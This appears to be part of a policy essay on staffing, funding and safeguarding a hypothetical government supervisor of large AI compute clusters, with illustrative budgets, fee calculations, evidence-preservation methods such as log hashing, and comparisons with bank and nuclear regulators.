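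The national laboratories are the most promising source of staff for scheduler work. Lawrence Livermore, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California, originally developed Slurm, one of the most widely used schedulers for large clusters. Contractors manage most of the laboratories for the Department of Energy, so staff there are not on the General Schedule. Ten people on loan could get a supervisor started, but the supervisor would have to keep them off examinations of any company with which their laboratory was negotiating a purchase or partnership.

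Fixed terms also suit the scheduler work, because knowledge of AI clusters goes out of date quickly. If 40 specialists served four-year terms, ten would leave every year. If each replacement needed six months to become fully useful, about five of the 40 would be learning at any time, which seems tolerable. Resident examiners and screening examiners should mostly be career staff, because they become more valuable as they learn how a particular operator works.

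### A shorter commission

The FDIC takes three and a half years to train an examiner because she must be able to judge a whole bank. A compute supervisor could commission single-subject specialists in about a year. They might spend three months learning law, evidence, interviewing and report-writing, six months working under a commissioned examiner at two or more sites, and three months leading one part of an examination. They would then take a practical test on a log with planted errors and answer questions from a board, as nuclear inspectors do.

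The holder of such a commission could sign findings on scheduler logs, for example, but not lead a full examination. Examiners-in-charge would need a broader qualification, which would take perhaps three years to earn.

The shorter route also loses fewer trainees. If 15.4% left each year, as early-career examiners at the FDIC may, an agency that wanted 70 commissioned specialists would have to recruit 83 people for a one-year course or 137 for a four-year one. The one-year course would be too short for a new graduate who had never run a cluster, so the agency would have to hire people with experience.

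The agency would have no commissioned compute examiners to supervise its first trainees. It would have to borrow bank examiners and nuclear inspectors to teach examination, while laboratory staff taught the technology. It could also examine only the 15 largest sites in its first year. An amendment to the British bill, published by UK Parliament, proposed a single cyber regulator that could not take on any function until ministers had reported on its staffing and technical expertise. A similar condition would suit a compute supervisor.

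### Who needs a security clearance

Most examiners would not need a security clearance, because most of the work involves commercial secrets rather than government ones. Examiners who use intelligence about front companies or visit clusters that do classified work would need one. The 30 screening examiners should have clearances, since BIS keeps its reports on foreign buyers on a classified website, and so should a few specialists and the agency's leaders.

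Requiring clearances for all staff would shrink the applicant pool, because the US normally grants them only to its citizens and many AI engineers are foreign nationals. It would also slow recruitment. If hiring took 148 days, as at the NRC, and a clearance took another 200, a recruit would wait almost a year to start. The agency could instead let new staff begin on unclassified work after an ordinary background check.

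### Reading sensitive files without taking them away

An operator's scheduler log shows when its customers train new models and how much computing they use. The operator's network diagrams would help someone plan the theft of a model. A supervisor that collected these files from every operator would become an attractive target.

US bank supervisors have faced this problem. In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that an intruder had read staff emails containing highly sensitive information about banks' finances. On 16 July 2026 the three federal agencies issued a joint statement on handling such information, announced in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026). Mondaq suggests the OCC's breach was part of the reason, although the agencies named no particular event.

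Under the new practice, examiners tell the bank at the start of an examination that it may identify files it considers highly sensitive. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) lists examples including network diagrams and detailed results of penetration tests, in which a bank pays people to try to break into its systems. If the examiners and the bank disagree, the bank can go to more senior officials.

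Examiners can then read the files at the bank, view them on the bank's own systems, or accept a redacted or summarised version, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Federal banking agencies adopt coordinated approach to protect highly sensitive information* (2026). They can also take copies with extra protection. An agency that suffers a material breach will tell the affected bank within 72 hours of discovering it, subject to legal considerations. The 72 hours start when the agency has reasonable grounds to believe that information was compromised and knows whose it was. The OCC's *Examinations* (2026) confirms that the statement covers community banks as well as large ones.

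Banks had asked for something like this. *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators*, from the securities trade association SIFMA, recommends access through software that the firm hosts, screen-sharing or visits. BPI, the lobby group for large banks, welcomed the statement because banks could keep sensitive data in their own systems. But the statement doesn't let banks refuse requests or give them any right they could enforce in court, and examiners can still keep a file with a supervisor's approval.

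The practice would suit a compute supervisor, with two changes. An operator that hosts the log can see which entries the examiner opens and learn what she suspects. She should therefore request far more entries than she needs and choose her sample from them on the agency's own equipment.

An operator could also change the log after the examiner left, so on her first day she could compute a hash of the whole log. A hash is a short string of characters calculated from a file, and changing even one entry produces a different string. The agency would keep the hash, her sample and her notes, and leave the log at the site under a legal order to preserve it. If the case went to court years later, the agency could use the hash to check whether the log had changed. The hash would not reveal anything the operator had falsified before she arrived, so she also needs the power and network records.

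### An illustrative budget

All the figures in this budget are illustrative. The budget assumes a staff of 250 and 60 sites with a total capacity of 25 gigawatts (GW), an average of 417 megawatts (MW) each. The scheduler specialists would also handle telemetry, the automatic measurements of power, temperature and network traffic that clusters produce.

| Staff | Number | Cost at $450,000 each |
|---|---|---|
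| Site examiners, two for each of 60 sites | 120 | $54.0 million |
| Scheduler and telemetry specialists | 40 | $18.0 million |
| Screening examiners | 30 | $13.5 million |
| Support staff | 60 | $27.0 million |
| Total | 250 | $112.5 million |

$112.5 million spread over 25,000 MW is $4,500 per megawatt a year. The $450,000 has to cover pay, benefits, travel, offices and computing, and is close to the OCC's planned 2026 spending of about $434,000 per full-time equivalent. Two examiners per site matches the NRC's minimum for nuclear plants.

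Adding $400,000 for each of the 70 specialists, to compete with AI companies, would raise the total by $28 million to $140.5 million, or $5,620 per megawatt. The specialists, who are 28% of the staff, would then account for 42% of the cost. Screening examiners can probably be hired without the extra money. Paying it only to the 40 scheduler specialists would bring the total down to $128.5 million, or $5,140 per megawatt.

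Congress might find the salaries harder to accept than the total. If a specialist's basic pay were $250,000 and $50,000 of the extra money went to taxes and benefits, she would earn $600,000, more than the President. The agency could instead pay a smaller premium and rely on fixed-term appointments, staff on loan from laboratories and the appeal of seeing inside every large cluster in the country. Evaluators such as METR have hired good people without paying what the largest AI companies do.

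The fee would be small compared with the cost of running a cluster. At an assumed $60 per megawatt-hour, a megawatt running all year uses about $526,000 of electricity, so a fee of $5,620 would add about 1% to that bill. A well-run operator would probably care more about the staff time spent on examinations.

The cost per megawatt depends heavily on the assumed capacity. The same agency would cost $9,367 per megawatt at 15 GW and only $2,810 at 50 GW, although it would need more people if the number of sites also grew. Smaller countries would pay much more per megawatt for the same expertise. According to The Legal 500's *Power For A Promise* (2026), the British government thinks the UK needs 6 GW of AI data centres by 2030, about three times the capacity of all its data centres now. The 70 specialists alone would cost $59.5 million a year, which is $2,380 per megawatt over 25 GW, $9,917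 over 6 GW and about $29,750 over the UK's present 2 GW. A country with so little capacity would do better to share specialists with its neighbours or with another regulator.

Operators could also argue about what the fee should be based on. A fee on rated load, the measure in the British bill, is simple to check against the power supply but would charge an ordinary web-hosting centre as much per megawatt as an AI cluster. A fee on accelerators alone would be fairer, but it would give operators a financial reason to under-declare the accelerators that examiners are counting. Charging by rated load only at sites with more than a set number of accelerators avoids most of both problems. The supervisor's rules could also overlap with others. Microsoft has asked the UK to exempt data centres that a company runs only to deliver services already covered by the bill, according to Mondaq's *The Cyber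 Security And Resilience Bill*. A compute supervisor that granted such an exemption would miss many of the largest clusters.

### If one operator pays 30%

The British government says ten operators earn 80% of UK data-centre revenue and hold two-thirds of working capacity. AI clusters could be more concentrated still. If one operator held 30% of the 25 GW, it would pay $42.15 million of the $140.5 million budget, enough to employ about 94 people at $450,000 each. Its share would be twice what a $3 trillion bank pays the OCC.

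Suppose this operator had 18 of the 60 sites and closed them all. The table shows what the others would have to pay, first if the agency kept all its staff and then if it cut the 36 examiners at those sites.

| | Before | After, with all staff | After, with 36 fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 25,000 MW | 17,500 MW | 17,500 MW |
| Budget | $140.5 million | $140.5 million | $124.3 million |
| Fee per megawatt | $5,620 | $8,029 | $7,103 |

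Even after the cuts, the remaining operators would pay 26% more, because the specialists and support staff cost much the same whether they serve 42 sites or 60. If the operators' fee stayed at $5,620, the agency would fall about $26 million short each year.

An operator is unlikely to close 7.5 GW of data centres to avoid a supervisor, and if it sold them, the buyer would owe the fee. It could more plausibly threaten to build its next cluster abroad, a risk that Heim and colleagues raise when they argue that several countries need to adopt oversight. Politicians may take this threat more seriously than the agency does, because they want the jobs and tax revenue. The UK has some leverage. In October 2026 it offered operators of strategic data centres faster access to grid power if they met conditions that include sharing information with the government. The government could add access for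 examiners to those conditions.

A legal limit on any one operator's share of the agency's funding would reduce its dependence on the largest operator but shift costs to smaller firms. With a 20% limit, the largest operator would pay $28.1 million, or $3,747 per megawatt, while the others would pay $6,423 per megawatt. Giving the largest company the lowest rate would be hard to defend. Public money could cover the difference instead, and would give the agency a source of income that no operator controls.

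### Testing the safeguards

If a statute set the fees, an agency head could not cut them by notice, as the OCC's Comptroller did in 2025. But with inflation of 3% a year, a fixed fee of $5,620 would buy about 14% less after five years. A fixed fee also would not track the amount of work, because income would double if capacity doubled at the same number of sites. A better law would set a minimum budget that rises with wages and the number of sites, and divide it by capacity each year to set the fee. The law should also set a minimum number of examiners per site, because money alone did not keep the OCC's workforce from shrinking.

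A reserve of one year's budget, $140.5 million, would cover the $26 million gap for more than five years. But a 10% surcharge on fees would take ten years to raise that much, and the agency would be most exposed in its early years, when it had few staff and no record of good work. A one-off appropriation at the start would solve this. Britain's rule that regulators may not make a profit might prevent a reserve of this size, although regulators there can charge before they spend.

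If operators paid a year in advance and got no refund when they left, the agency would have up to 12 months to adjust. Requiring them to pay for a second year would bring in another $42.15 million from the largest operator. A bankrupt operator might not pay for either year, so the law could require large operators to deposit the money when they get their licence.

Cooling-off rules cost more when staff serve fixed terms, because more people leave each year. Suppose the law barred examiners for a year from joining any operator they had examined in their last two years, and the agency paid them in the meantime. If 6% of the 190 examiners and specialists left each year, on average pay of $250,000, this would cost about $2.9 million, or 2% of the budget. If all 70 specialists were on four-year terms and earned $400,000, 17 or 18 of them would leave each year, and paying them alone would cost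 about $7 million, or 5%. Scheduler specialists might examine every large operator within two years, so the rule would shut them out of most of their profession for that year. Recruits to those jobs may accept no more than six months' paid leave and a strict ban on using confidential information.

Neither rule would prevent a leak by a serving employee, like the one at the New York Fed. Keeping files at the operators' sites would help more, because the agency's employees can't forward files it doesn't hold.

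An outside audit could test the examiners' judgement as well as the agency's accounts. Each year, auditors who reported to the legislature could choose five of the 60 sites at random and repeat part of the examination, including its log samples and customer checks. Two teams of four, at $450,000 a person, would cost $3.6 million, or 2.6% of the budget. The money should go directly to the auditors so that the agency can't cut their funding.

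Re-examining five sites a year would reach each site about once in 12 years, and it would probably miss a single lenient examiner. If auditors could read the examiners' drafts, it could still reveal a pattern, such as findings made on site but missing from the final report. Auditors should also compare findings at the largest operator with findings elsewhere, though they would need several years of results to tell favouritism from chance.
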